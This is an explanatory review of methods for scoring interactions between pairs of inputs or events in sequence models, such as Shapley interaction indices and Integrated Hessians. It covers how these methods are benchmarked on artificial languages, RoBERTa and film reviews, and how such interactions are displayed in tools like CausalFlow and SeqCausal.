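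A second experiment compared the scores directly with the formula, without retraining. It used five inputs, and all ten pairs had a term in the label. Averaged over the dataset, Integrated Hessians, the Shapley interaction index and the plain Hessian all ranked the ten pairs perfectly. For individual predictions on the version with products, the rank correlations were 0.991 for Integrated Hessians, 0.992 for the Shapley interaction index and 0.008 for the plain Hessian. A method can therefore rank pairs correctly over a dataset but fail to do so for individual predictions.

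When the terms were maxima and minima, the correlations for individual predictions fell to 0.313 for Integrated Hessians and 0.271 for the Shapley interaction index. Janizek and colleagues calculated the Shapley interaction index exhaustively, so sampling error can't explain its low score. The answer key may be at fault, since it counts each whole term as interaction. With zeros as the baseline, max(1, 2) has a second difference of 2 − 1 − 2 + 0 = −1, but the answer key gives it 2. For a product, the term and its second difference are equal. Remove-and-retrain has the same flaw, because adding noise to a maximum also removes its two inputs' separate effects.

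Janizek and colleagues also compared the scores with those from a network with random weights and those from a network trained on shuffled labels. Both correlations were zero, as they should be if the scores depend on what the network has learned. Some explanation methods fail this basic check, but passing it is only weak evidence that the scores are right.

### Networks trained on artificial languages

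The formulas above don't involve sequences. Jumelet and Zuidema tested sequence models more directly by training small networks to recognise artificial languages. They generated strings from a grammar, corrupted copies with small changes, and trained a network to tell the two apart until it made no mistakes on the training or test strings. They call this a grey box because the task gives good evidence of what the network must be using, even though nobody has traced its calculations. (A glass box would be a network built by hand.) The published scores are for an LSTM with one layer of 20 units, and small transformers gave similar results.

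One measure is the average relative rank. For each event with a true partner, it ranks the event's interactions with all other events and rescales the partner's rank so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. If the true partner comes third among 11 candidates, its relative rank is 0.8. Random scores average about 0.5.

In the simplest language, a string's first two symbols must be identical and the rest don't matter, so the first two symbols are the only true pair. The Shapley interaction index scored 0.70 with a zero baseline, and 1.00 when Jumelet and Zuidema averaged over baselines drawn from real strings. Integrated Hessians scored 1.00 with well-formed strings as baselines and 0.31 with corrupted ones, while Archipelago scored 0.24 with well-formed strings and 1.00 with corrupted ones. The paper's conclusion that these two methods "consistently fail" is therefore too strong, but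 an analyst with a real model would not know which baselines to trust.

The main test used a language of nested round and square brackets, such as "([])", in which each opening bracket must match its closing bracket. These are the scores for several baselines:

| Method | Zeros | Other bracket type | Well-formed strings | Symbols drawn independently | Symbols drawn jointly | Symbols drawn to fit the rest |
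|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing both events | 0.684 | 1.000 | 0.916 | 0.822 | 0.938 | 0.956 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.555 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 0.876 | 0.923 | 0.989 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 0.583 | 0.999 | 0.876 | 0.881 | 0.952 | 0.991 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.591 | 0.837 | 0.723 | – | – | – |
| Archipelago | 0.466 | 0.528 | 0.250 | – | – | – |

Archipelago's best result was 0.554, with corrupted strings as baselines, and the plain Hessian scored 0.413. These results may underestimate how well Archipelago detects pairs. Jumelet and Zuidema describe its score as the effect of a whole merged set, but Archipelago first ranks pairs by a squared second difference.

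### Why the baseline matters so much

The baseline in the second column of the table replaces each round bracket with a square one and vice versa. To see why it works, suppose the network outputs 1 for a well-formed string and 0 for any other. In "([])", the first and last brackets match. Swapping either one alone breaks the string, but swapping both gives "[[]]", which is well-formed, so their second difference is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. The first two brackets don't match, and swapping both gives "[(])", which is not well-formed, so their second difference is only 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1.

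Suppose the baseline is a vector of zeros and the network rejects every string with a missing bracket. The output is 1 for the complete string and 0 for all masked versions, so every pair gets the same score. Even an exact index can't rank the true partner above the others, so a result close to 0.5 doesn't mean the index is wrong. The real network may respond less consistently to zeros, since they weren't in its training data, but this baseline would be uninformative even with an ideal network.

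Conditional resampling scored almost as well as swapping, and it doesn't need a special mapping for each task. But it chooses each replacement to fit the remaining symbols, so the replacements contain information about the grammar. Some of its success could therefore come from the data rather than the model, just as correlated events can appear to interact in a purely additive model. Running the same test on an untrained network would show how much. Swapping doesn't have this problem, because it changes each bracket without regard to its partner.

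In the bracket language, a network could reach perfect accuracy just by counting brackets, although Jumelet and Zuidema argue that perfect accuracy requires following the grammar. They made each corrupted string by changing one bracket, which always leaves unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets of some type. But a network that only counted would also accept "[(])", and the first two brackets of "([])" would then have a second difference of 2, like a true pair. Such a network would be very unlikely to produce the perfect scores in the table, so this one had almost certainly learned which brackets belong together. If so, the low scores elsewhere in the table come from the methods and baselines, not from a failure to learn the rule.

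The first row of the table, "Removing both events", is a more serious problem for the test. It measures v(N) − v(N without i and j), which isn't an interaction because it doesn't subtract the two events' separate effects, yet it gets a perfect score with swapped brackets. (As printed, the formula gives the true pair in the example the lowest value, 0, and the false pair 1, so the published ranking presumably reverses the sign.) Any single swap breaks the string, so every bracket has roughly the same separate effect, and subtracting these effects hardly changes the ranking. The test can therefore show that a method finds the right pairs in this language, but not that it distinguishes interactions from separate effects.

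A third language consisted of palindromes, where each symbol in the first half must match one in the second half. A baseline of zeros again did badly, scoring 0.472 with the Shapley interaction index. Replacing each symbol with another while keeping the palindrome intact scored 0.933, and averaging over well-formed strings gave a perfect score. These two baselines ranked in the opposite order on the bracket language. Integrated Hessians scored at most 0.693 on palindromes.

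The choice between the two Shapley indices mattered much less than the choice of baseline. On the bracket language, the indices never differed by more than 0.08 with the same baseline, while changing the baseline changed the Shapley interaction index by up to 0.445. An analyst would do better to spend time choosing the baseline than choosing the index, although much of the theoretical literature is about which index to use.

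### From small networks to RoBERTa

Jumelet and Zuidema next tested their methods on RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, after fine-tuning it to judge whether English sentences are grammatically acceptable. They treated grammatical dependencies, identified by an automatic parser, as the correct interactions. For example, in "the old dog slept", "old" depends on "dog", so the two words should interact strongly. They used only sentences of up to 14 words, which were short enough to calculate the Shapley indices exactly.

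| Method | Zeros | Padding token | Words drawn independently | Words drawn jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing both events | 0.702 | 0.757 | 0.518 | 0.491 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.746 | 0.668 | 0.714 | 0.696 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 0.741 | 0.708 | 0.704 | 0.658 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.577 | 0.516 | – | – |

Zeros were among the worst baselines for the artificial languages, but here they are the best baseline for both Shapley indices. The method that doesn't subtract separate effects gets the highest score, 0.757, with padding tokens as the baseline, but falls to chance when sampled words replace them. Jumelet and Zuidema did not test conditional resampling on RoBERTa because they would have needed another language model to supply the replacements.

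Jumelet and Zuidema offer two explanations for the change in order. Results from small networks may not carry over to large ones, or the methods may work but RoBERTa may rely less on dependencies than expected. The test can't show which is right, because nobody knows how much RoBERTa relies on dependencies. They call the wider difficulty the Attribution Generalisation problem and regard it as unsolved. They found only a weak correlation, 0.14, between how well the scores matched the dependencies and the model's judgement of a sentence.

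Scores of 0.7 are well above the 0.5 expected by chance, but a method that simply gave high scores to nearby words would also beat 0.5 on this answer key, because English words often depend on a neighbour. Comparing each method with a ranking by distance would show whether it had found any grammar beyond that. This comparison matters even more for clinical or log data, where events close together in time are often related for reasons that have nothing to do with the model.

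### Predicting behaviour on changed questions

Ye and colleagues asked whether an explanation of one prediction helps to predict what the model will do when the input changes, rather than which pairs the model uses. They used realistic changes, because hiding most of a question can turn it into nonsense. A RoBERTa model answered questions about passages, such as "Were Ulrich Walter and Léopold Eyharts both from Germany?" The passage for this question calls one man German and links the other to the French Air Force. The researchers made four versions of it by changing "German" to "French", "French" to "German", both or neither, and recorded whether the model's answer ever changed.

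For each explanation method, they added up the scores of the two nationality words in the original passage or, for pairwise methods, the scores of every pair that included either word. If the total was above a threshold, they predicted that the answer would change. The second test used two-step questions, such as what the footballer Kasper Schmeichel's father was voted to be in 1992. To see whether the model could be misled, they added a sentence about someone else's award, which would fit the question if the step of identifying the father were skipped. The third test used distracting sentences from an existing version of SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

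| Test | Examples | Always guessing the commoner outcome | Best single-word method | Archipelago | Attention attribution | Layer-by-layer attention attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no comparisons | 50 | 52.0 | 72.0 | 56.0 | 66.0 | 84.0 |
| Two-step questions | 50 | 56.0 | 76.0 | 62.0 | 72.0 | 78.0 |
| Distracting sentences | 276 | 52.1 | 67.7 | 58.6 | 69.4 | 70.0 |

The 84% for yes/no comparisons is the most encouraging result. In one example, the model correctly answered that two films were both documentaries, and Integrated Gradients gave the word "documentary" a high score in both descriptions. But the model still answered "yes" when Ye and colleagues changed one or both words to "romance". The layer-by-layer attention scores looked less sensible to a human reader, but they correctly gave little weight to connections with "documentary".

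On the other two tests, the best pairwise method was only about two percentage points ahead of the best single-word method, which in the two-step test is one question out of 50. Every method's accuracy is also inflated, because Ye and colleagues chose each threshold to maximise accuracy on the same examples they used to measure it.

These results are weak evidence for interaction scores in particular. The best-performing method measures the contribution of attention connections, which is not a second difference. Archipelago, which uses second differences to find its pairs, scored close to chance on the yes/no questions, perhaps because it scores a group of words with nearly all the other text hidden. Summing the scores of all pairs that contain a word also turns them back into single-word scores, so a method could do well in this test while matching words to the wrong partners.

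The same four versions would allow a better test because they are the four inputs of a second difference. Suppose the question is whether two films come from the same company, and the output is the probability of "yes". A model that compares the companies gives 1 when both are Disney, 0 when only one is changed to Universal, and 1 when both are, so the second difference is 2. For a model that always answers "yes", it is 0. Researchers could compare the reported score for that pair of words with the second difference. The result would apply only to those substitutions, but the inputs would be fluent, unmasked text that the model might really receive.

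Ye and colleagues also found that reordering the paragraphs often changed the model's answer, probably because the model had learned where answers tend to appear. They couldn't have predicted this from any of their explanations. Scores for words or pairs of words don't include the effect of position unless the analyst treats position as a separate event. This omission could matter for a model of dated medical visits.

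### Four rankings of one film review

Without an answer key, researchers can at least compare methods with one another. Tsai and colleagues did this for five short film reviews and a BERT classifier with 82% accuracy. One review begins "Truly appalling waste of space" and says that the writer and a friend turned the film off before the end. The model gave it a 0.2% chance of being positive. These are the pairs of words or punctuation marks with the largest scores, leaving out each event's interaction with itself:

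| Method | Largest | Second largest |
|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | appalling, waste (+0.257) | tried, waste (+0.167) |
| Shapley–Taylor index | appalling, waste (+0.298) | Truly, waste (−0.296) |
| Shapley interaction index | tried, watch (−0.365) | appalling, waste (+0.293) |
| Integrated Hessians | the, end (−13.784) | the, full stop (+9.472) |

The positive score for "appalling" and "waste" reflects the same kind of redundancy as in "bad, awful". The first three methods all include it near the top, but it is not among the 15 largest Integrated Hessians scores. The largest of those scores in magnitude, −31.568, is the interaction of "the" with itself. Even in log-odds, the model's output for this review is only about −6.2. Integrated Hessians scores should add up to the change in output from the baseline, so either enormous scores cancel one another or the numerical integration was inaccurate.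 Adding up the whole table of scores would quickly show which.

Sampling error probably explains some of the disagreement among the other three indices. On 15-word reviews, Tsai and colleagues needed about 900 model runs to estimate Faith-Shap to a set accuracy, 2,800 for Shapley–Taylor and 4,000 for the Shapley interaction index. This review has 29 words and 406 pairs, nearly four times as many pairs as a 15-word review, and Tsai and colleagues estimated Faith-Shap and Shapley–Taylor from 4,000 samples each. The paper gives two Faith-Shap scores for "appalling" and "waste", 0.357 in the main text and 0.257 in the appendix, with the same stated settings. That gap is larger than the differences between the three indices for this pair.

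In the other four reviews, the three indices agree on the strongest pair, such as "Never" and "forgot" in "I have Never forgot this movie". A dominant interaction seems to show up whichever index the analyst picks, but the order of the weaker ones is much less dependable. The agreement is not independent confirmation, because all three indices use the same value function, which deletes absent words from the text. A misleading baseline would therefore affect all three.

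### Pairs that people expect

*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* includes a small test with human labels on a current language model, Gemma 3. The researchers wrote prompts and marked two to four pairs of tokens in each prompt that should interact, including negations and words that belong together. They measured recall, the share of these pairs that a method finds. They mainly compared AttnLRP, which scores single tokens, with its Metagame version, which scores pairs.

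In one prompt about a chest scan, the Metagame version gave high scores to "chest" with "ct" and to "class" with "ify", the two pieces of "classify". It also showed that the presence of "embolism" raises the attribution of "pulmonary", while the presence of "pulmonary" lowers that of "embolism". All of this is believable, but the two halves of a word are bound to depend on each other, so we learn little about how the model classifies a scan from finding that they do.

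The labels also record only what people expect, so a method may miss a labelled pair because Gemma never combined those words. Recall doesn't penalise a method for ranking unlabelled pairs highly.

The researchers present this test as a showcase of a few prompts and suggest that a more rigorous comparison could use insertion and deletion curves for pairs of tokens. These curves track the output as an analyst adds or removes pairs in order of their scores. They would test the model itself and need no human labels. But removing a pair also removes each token's separate effect, so in the earlier formula, a ranking that put x₁ and x₂ first would do better than one that correctly picked x₃ and x₄. To prevent this, the analyst would also have to remove each token on its own and subtract those effects.

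## Displaying interactions across an event sequence

A sequence of 200 events has 19,900 pairs, too many to read as a list, so analysts usually plot the scores. The standard plot of Shapley values has one bar per event. The bar's length shows strength and its colour shows sign, but the plot doesn't show interactions between pairs. *FINCH* (2025), which introduces a display for interactions in single predictions, points out that such a plot can also mislead when inputs are highly correlated, because one input may get all of their combined influence or they may share it.

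The displays that do show pairs have different strengths:

| Display | Sign | Strength | Direction | Order and time gaps | Hard to read beyond about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix of events | Colour | Depth of colour | Row to column | Order, but rarely gaps | 50 labelled events |
| Arcs over the sequence | Colour | Thickness | Arrowheads | Both | 20 arcs |
| Graph of event types | Colour | Thickness | Arrowheads | Usually neither | 20–30 event types |
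| Flows along a timeline | Colour | Width, unless it counts sequences | From cause to effect | Order, sometimes gaps | A dozen events |
| Bars on a timeline, for one chosen event | Up or down | Height | Needs a second set of bars | Both | 300 events |

The limit for graphs comes from *CausalFlow* (Xie, He and Wu, 2020), which tested its own layout. The other limits are rough estimates for a screen 1,000 pixels wide. Any of these displays can show interactions, influence or estimated causes, and they look the same in each case, so each needs a caption identifying which it shows.

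### Matrices

A matrix lists the events in order on both axes and colours the cell for each pair, often red for a positive score and blue for a negative one. Influence is directional, so its scores fill the whole matrix, with sources as rows and targets as columns. Interaction scores are symmetric, so the cells below the diagonal repeat those above it, and an analyst could use one half for a second measure, such as the second difference with every other event present.

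The diagonal is a good place to show each event's separate effect, which readers need to interpret a negative interaction. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) points out that an interaction's sign and strength don't show whether two inputs substitute for each other or one switches the other off. For example, suppose "foreign login" and "unknown device" each raise a log monitor's alarm score by 1, and both together raise it by only 1. The second difference is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Now suppose a foreign login raises the score by 1 unless the log also records an approved trip, which has no effect alone. The second difference is 0 − 1 − 0 + 0, again −1. The interaction cell is the same in both cases, but the diagonal shows 1 and 1 in the first and 1 and 0 in the second.

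If each label needs 20 pixels, a grid of event pairs on a 1,000-pixel screen can show 50 events. Without labels, it can show 1,000 events at one pixel per event, and regular patterns remain visible, such as the blocks and lines in nucleotide dependency maps. Film reviews and medical records rarely have such patterns, so a single strong interaction would appear as an isolated coloured pixel.

Evenly spaced rows also hide time gaps. Spacing the rows by date doesn't help much with a ten-year medical record, because each day gets about a quarter of a pixel and all the events of a hospital stay overlap.

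Colour scales can also mislead. In the plots of the two sentiment models compared earlier, the same shade represented values that differed by a factor of more than 250.

### Arcs and bars

Arcs connect interacting events while leaving the sequence readable. In a sentence, a curve can join "not" to "bad", and on a timeline the width of the curve shows the time between two events. However, many arcs clutter the display because they cross. Drawing every pair in a 20-word sentence takes 190 arcs, which cross 4,845 times. Even 20 arcs with randomly placed ends cross about 63 times.

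Arcs therefore work best when few pairs matter. *Comparing Native and Non-native English Speakers' Behaviors in Collaborative Writing* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about showing how often writers move from one activity to another. The researchers compared a tree, a matrix and an arc diagram, and chose arcs because frequent moves filled only a few cells of the matrix and unwanted arcs were easy to hide. Their arcs show how often one event follows another, rather than influence or interaction.

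Xie and colleagues considered but rejected arcs for showing causes. Their users could easily find the events linked to a target but had trouble following a path through several links. That difficulty matters less for interactions, since a pair is not a step in a path.

For longer sequences, an analyst can choose one event and draw a bar at every other event to show its interaction with the chosen one. This is a single row of the matrix, drawn with the correct time gaps. The analyst has to know which event to choose, though, and sees only that event's interactions.

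Arcs, bars and matrix cells can't show a set of three events. *HyperSHAP* (2025), a study of how the settings of a training procedure interact, uses an UpSet plot for such sets. Each bar shows a set's score, and the dots below it mark the set's members. The plot ranks the bars by absolute value, so it doesn't show the order of the events.

### Graphs

A graph draws events as circles and scores as links, so it can place strongly connected events close together even if they are far apart in the sequence. *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations* (2026) does this for attention between a language model's tokens, although attention is not a measure of interaction. The tokens start in a spiral, and a layout algorithm rearranges them over 100 steps according to their attention weights. The layout treats the weights as symmetric, so position on the page doesn't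 show direction. According to the paper, drawing every connection would produce a dense "hairball".

Graphs can also be more specific than a matrix of positions. *Addressing the unmet need for visualizing Conditional Random Fields in Biological Data* (Ray, Wolock and colleagues, 2014) describes StickWRLD, a tool for displaying dependencies in families of related sequences. It draws a separate marker for each letter at each position and links letters instead of whole positions. In one group of transfer RNAs, for instance, a G at position 6 almost always occurs with a C at position 9. A matrix with one score per pair of positions would show that the two positions depend on each other but not which letters go together. StickWRLD's links represent dependencies in the data, not attributions of a model's prediction.

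### CausalFlow

*Survey on Visual Analysis of Event Sequence Data* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2020) found very little visual work on causes in event sequences. CausalFlow, from the same year, estimates causes from a dataset rather than explaining a trained model. For each sequence, it counts the event types in the first event, the first two events, and so on, and puts each set of counts in a row of a table. The PC algorithm then links every pair of event types and deletes a link if the two are independent after accounting for some set of other types. Rows from the same sequence overlap heavily, so standard independence tests can make a weak link look well supported.

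The system draws the remaining links as a graph that runs from causes on the left to effects on the right, with thicker links for stronger relationships. The links have no sign, so they don't distinguish an event that promotes another from one that prevents it. A second view, the causal flow, puts a common sequence of events across the top. Each event has a circle below it, placed lower than the circles of its causes, and bands run down from causes to effects. This view shows the order of events and the direction of causation, but not the time between events. If two bands meet at one event, both sources are estimated causes of it, but the view doesn't show whether they interact.

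Xie and colleagues evaluated CausalFlow with two case studies, each with two experts. One case study used 196 sequences of rises in air pollution in Beijing and ten other cities. The system sorted the sequences into two groups and produced a graph for each. The graph for the larger group linked heavy haze in Beijing to heavy haze in Baoding, southwest of Beijing. The other graph linked Beijing's haze to Tianjin and Tangshan, to the southeast. The experts thought the groups might reflect different wind directions. But the data didn't include wind, and calm weather across the region could also raise pollution in several cities one after another.

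The other study used strokes from nine table tennis matches. Two common patterns contained a block and an attack in opposite orders. The experts could reconcile these seemingly contradictory patterns because the causal flow showed a topspin shot as the cause of both strokes. The system had split the strokes into four groups, however, and in one group the link ran from attack to topspin instead. The experts explained this as a change in which player controlled the rally. Some differences between groups are inevitable because the algorithm assigns each sequence to the graph that fits it best. In both studies, experts found plausible explanations with the system, but neither study tested whether those explanations were true.

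### SeqCausal

Jin, Guo and colleagues (2020) introduced SeqCausal in *Visual Causality Analysis of Event Sequence Data*. SeqCausal fits a Hawkes process and draws the influence of each event type on the others. They call this influence Granger causality. Each link's strength is averaged over different delays, so an immediate effect and a late one can look the same.

A user starts with an outcome and adds its causes one layer at a time, which keeps the graph small. Colour shows the strength of each cause, and a ring around each cause shows how many sequences contain it followed by the effect. The user can confirm or delete links, and the system then refits the model with deleted links fixed at zero and confirmed links exempt from the penalty that removes weak ones. The final graph partly reflects the user's beliefs, so its agreement with expert opinion is not independent evidence that the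 graph is correct.

To check a link from A to B, the user opens the causal sequence view. It divides the sequences into those with A but no later B, those with A and then B, and those with B but no earlier A. The height of each flow shows how many sequences it contains, and the other possible causes appear along the flows in their average order.

This view leaves out the sequences with neither event, which a reader needs to judge the link between A and B. Suppose each of the three flows contains 50 sequences. The view looks the same whether another 50 or another 850 sequences have neither event. With 50, B occurs in half of the sequences with A and half of those without it, so A appears to make no difference. With 850, B still occurs in half of the sequences with A but in only 6% of those without it.

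Two lung specialists used SeqCausal for an hour on hospital records. Among 127 pneumonia patients in their fifties, they found a cycle of mutual influence between oxygen, carbon dioxide and acidity in the blood, which matched their medical knowledge. The antibiotic aztreonam appeared to help these patients but not 174 patients in their eighties. The younger group had 93 event types and therefore 8,649 possible links, which is a lot to estimate from 127 patients. Treatments also weren't randomly assigned.

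The doctors liked the graph and the sequence view. The matrix for comparing two groups divides each cell into an outer area for one group and an inner area for the other. The doctors found it "a bit overwhelming", and one suggested describing the differences in words instead. Their feedback is useful to designers, but it comes from only two people, both of whom had helped to set the system's requirements.

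Jin and colleagues acknowledge that SeqCausal can't find combined causes. If two treatments cure a symptom only when a patient takes both, the system lists each as a separate cause. A view with four groups (neither treatment, each one alone, and both) would let users compare the cure rates and calculate their second difference.

### Averaging over sequences

Displays for a whole dataset have to combine scores from many sequences. Suppose a pair of event types scores +0.4 in half of the sequences and −0.4 in the other half. The mean is zero, so the pair disappears from a display of signed means. The mean of the absolute values is 0.4, which keeps the pair visible but loses its sign and makes it look like a pair that always scores +0.4. Adding the standard deviation separates these cases:

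| Scores of the pair | Mean | Mean of absolute values | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always +0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| +0.4 in half, −0.4 in half | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| +0.8 in half, 0 in half | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging absolute values also makes noise look like interaction. If two events never interact but the estimates of their interaction have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.4, the mean absolute value is about 0.32.

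Measuring an interaction in probability can itself make its sign change, so an analyst who finds a pair with mixed signs should repeat the calculation in log-odds before looking for a medical explanation.

*Visualizing complex feature interactions and feature sharing in genomic deep neural networks* (Liu, Zeng and Gifford, 2019) introduced DeepResolve, a method for visualising the channels of a genomic network, each of which detects a short DNA pattern. The method starts with random activity in the channels and adjusts it to maximise the network's score for a class, then repeats this from other random starting points. Each run gives every channel a score, drawn as a red circle if positive and a blue one if negative, with larger circles for stronger scores. A second row of circles deals with mixed signs by showing how much each channel's score varies between runs.

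Liu and colleagues tested this on a network trained to accept DNA sequences that contained one required pattern and exactly one of two others. The channels for the two alternatives had opposite signs from run to run. The display correctly marked these channels as non-additive, whereas an ordinary mean could have hidden them.

However, the display doesn't show all interactions. Liu and colleagues class the required pattern as additive because it always helps, even though it has an effect only when one of the alternatives is also present. The display also doesn't link interacting pairs, so readers have to find them by looking for opposite signs. It averages over positions, which removes information about order and spacing.

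### From attention matrices to a table of event types

Karami, Atienza and Ionescu (2024), in *TEE4EHR*, combine attention matrices from many patients into one table. Their transformer predicts which laboratory tests a hospital will order next, and each event is a set of tests ordered together. The attention weights from an event to the earlier ones add up to 1. Karami and colleagues multiply each weight by the number of earlier events available, so a scaled weight of 1 is an average share. For event types m and n, they then calculate

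Cₘₙ = (number of times n comes before m) / (number of patients),

Iₘₙ = (number of those times when the scaled weight from m to n exceeds ε) / (number of those times).

(The sums as printed cover the wrong half of the attention matrix, so these formulas follow the paper's description of them.)

Suppose n comes before m four times, with scaled weights of 5, 2.1, 1.9 and 0.1, and the threshold ε is 2. Then Iₘₙ is 2/4 = 0.5. The formula counts 5 and 2.1 equally but does not count 1.9, even though it is close to 2.1. The formula also gives long records more influence. A patient with 50 glucose tests contributes 1,225 pairs of tests, whereas a patient with two tests contributes one. Calculating each patient's share first and then averaging the shares would prevent this.

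Karami and colleagues compared two groups of intensive-care patients, one with 22% mortality and the other with 7%. In the higher-mortality group, large sets of tests had high scores as sources for smaller sets. In the lower-mortality group, the scores were lower and more scattered. The researchers say these results may not be easy to explain medically, and they expect clearer results from events such as diagnoses and medications.

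Each entry in what the paper calls an interaction matrix has a source and a target, so the table shows at most one event's influence on another, not an interaction between them. The entries have no sign, and a high attention weight doesn't guarantee a large effect on the prediction.

### Thresholds, rankings and event types

Zinat, Sakhamuri and colleagues (2024), in *A Multi-Level Task Framework for Event Sequence Analysis*, reviewed 58 papers and found three main ways to simplify event sequences: aggregating, summarising and segmenting them. Segmenting can remove most of the possible interactions. For example, dividing a sequence of 200 events into ten segments of 20 leaves only 1,900 of its 19,900 pairs within a segment.

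Hiding scores below a threshold removes noise, but it also removes weak interactions that matter together. If one event has 30 interactions of 0.05 each, a threshold of 0.1 hides all of them, while a single interaction of 0.3 elsewhere stays visible. Ray and colleagues report that in biology, loose groups of weak dependencies are often more important than the strongest individual ones. They therefore argue against removing any link without inspecting it, but a family of sequences with 300 positions has 44,850 pairs to inspect.

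Frequency thresholds have a different bias. In another SeqCausal case study, a Reddit user studied how people came to comment in one political community and kept only links that held in at least 30% of the sequences. This made the graph readable but favoured large communities.

A hidden score should also look different from a score of zero. *Interactive Visualization for Explaining Value-level Feature Attribution in Event Prediction with RNNs* (Wang, Wang and Ma, 2020) presents a display of single-event attributions in which users filter events by attention. The display marks filtered values as missing, because zero could be a real and important value. In an interaction matrix, grey cells for hidden pairs and white cells for zeros would make the same distinction.

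Ranking keeps a fixed number or share of the pairs, so some pairs always appear in the display, even if the model has no interactions. If all 19,900 pairs in a sequence have a true score of zero and the estimates have a standard error of 0.05, the largest estimate will typically have a magnitude of about 0.2. Error bars would help readers notice this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) builds graphs from the top-scoring token interactions and gives every link the same weight in both directions, so the graph doesn't show which of the selected interactions were strongest.

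Grouping events by type makes long sequences manageable, but each cell of the resulting table then combines both orders of the two events, and combines gaps of a day with gaps of ten years. An analyst can separate these cases, but this makes the table larger. With 25 event types, a table that ignores order and time gap has 325 cells, including pairs of the same type. Separating the pairs by order and into four ranges of time gap increases this to 2,500 cells, so each average comes from far fewer pairs.
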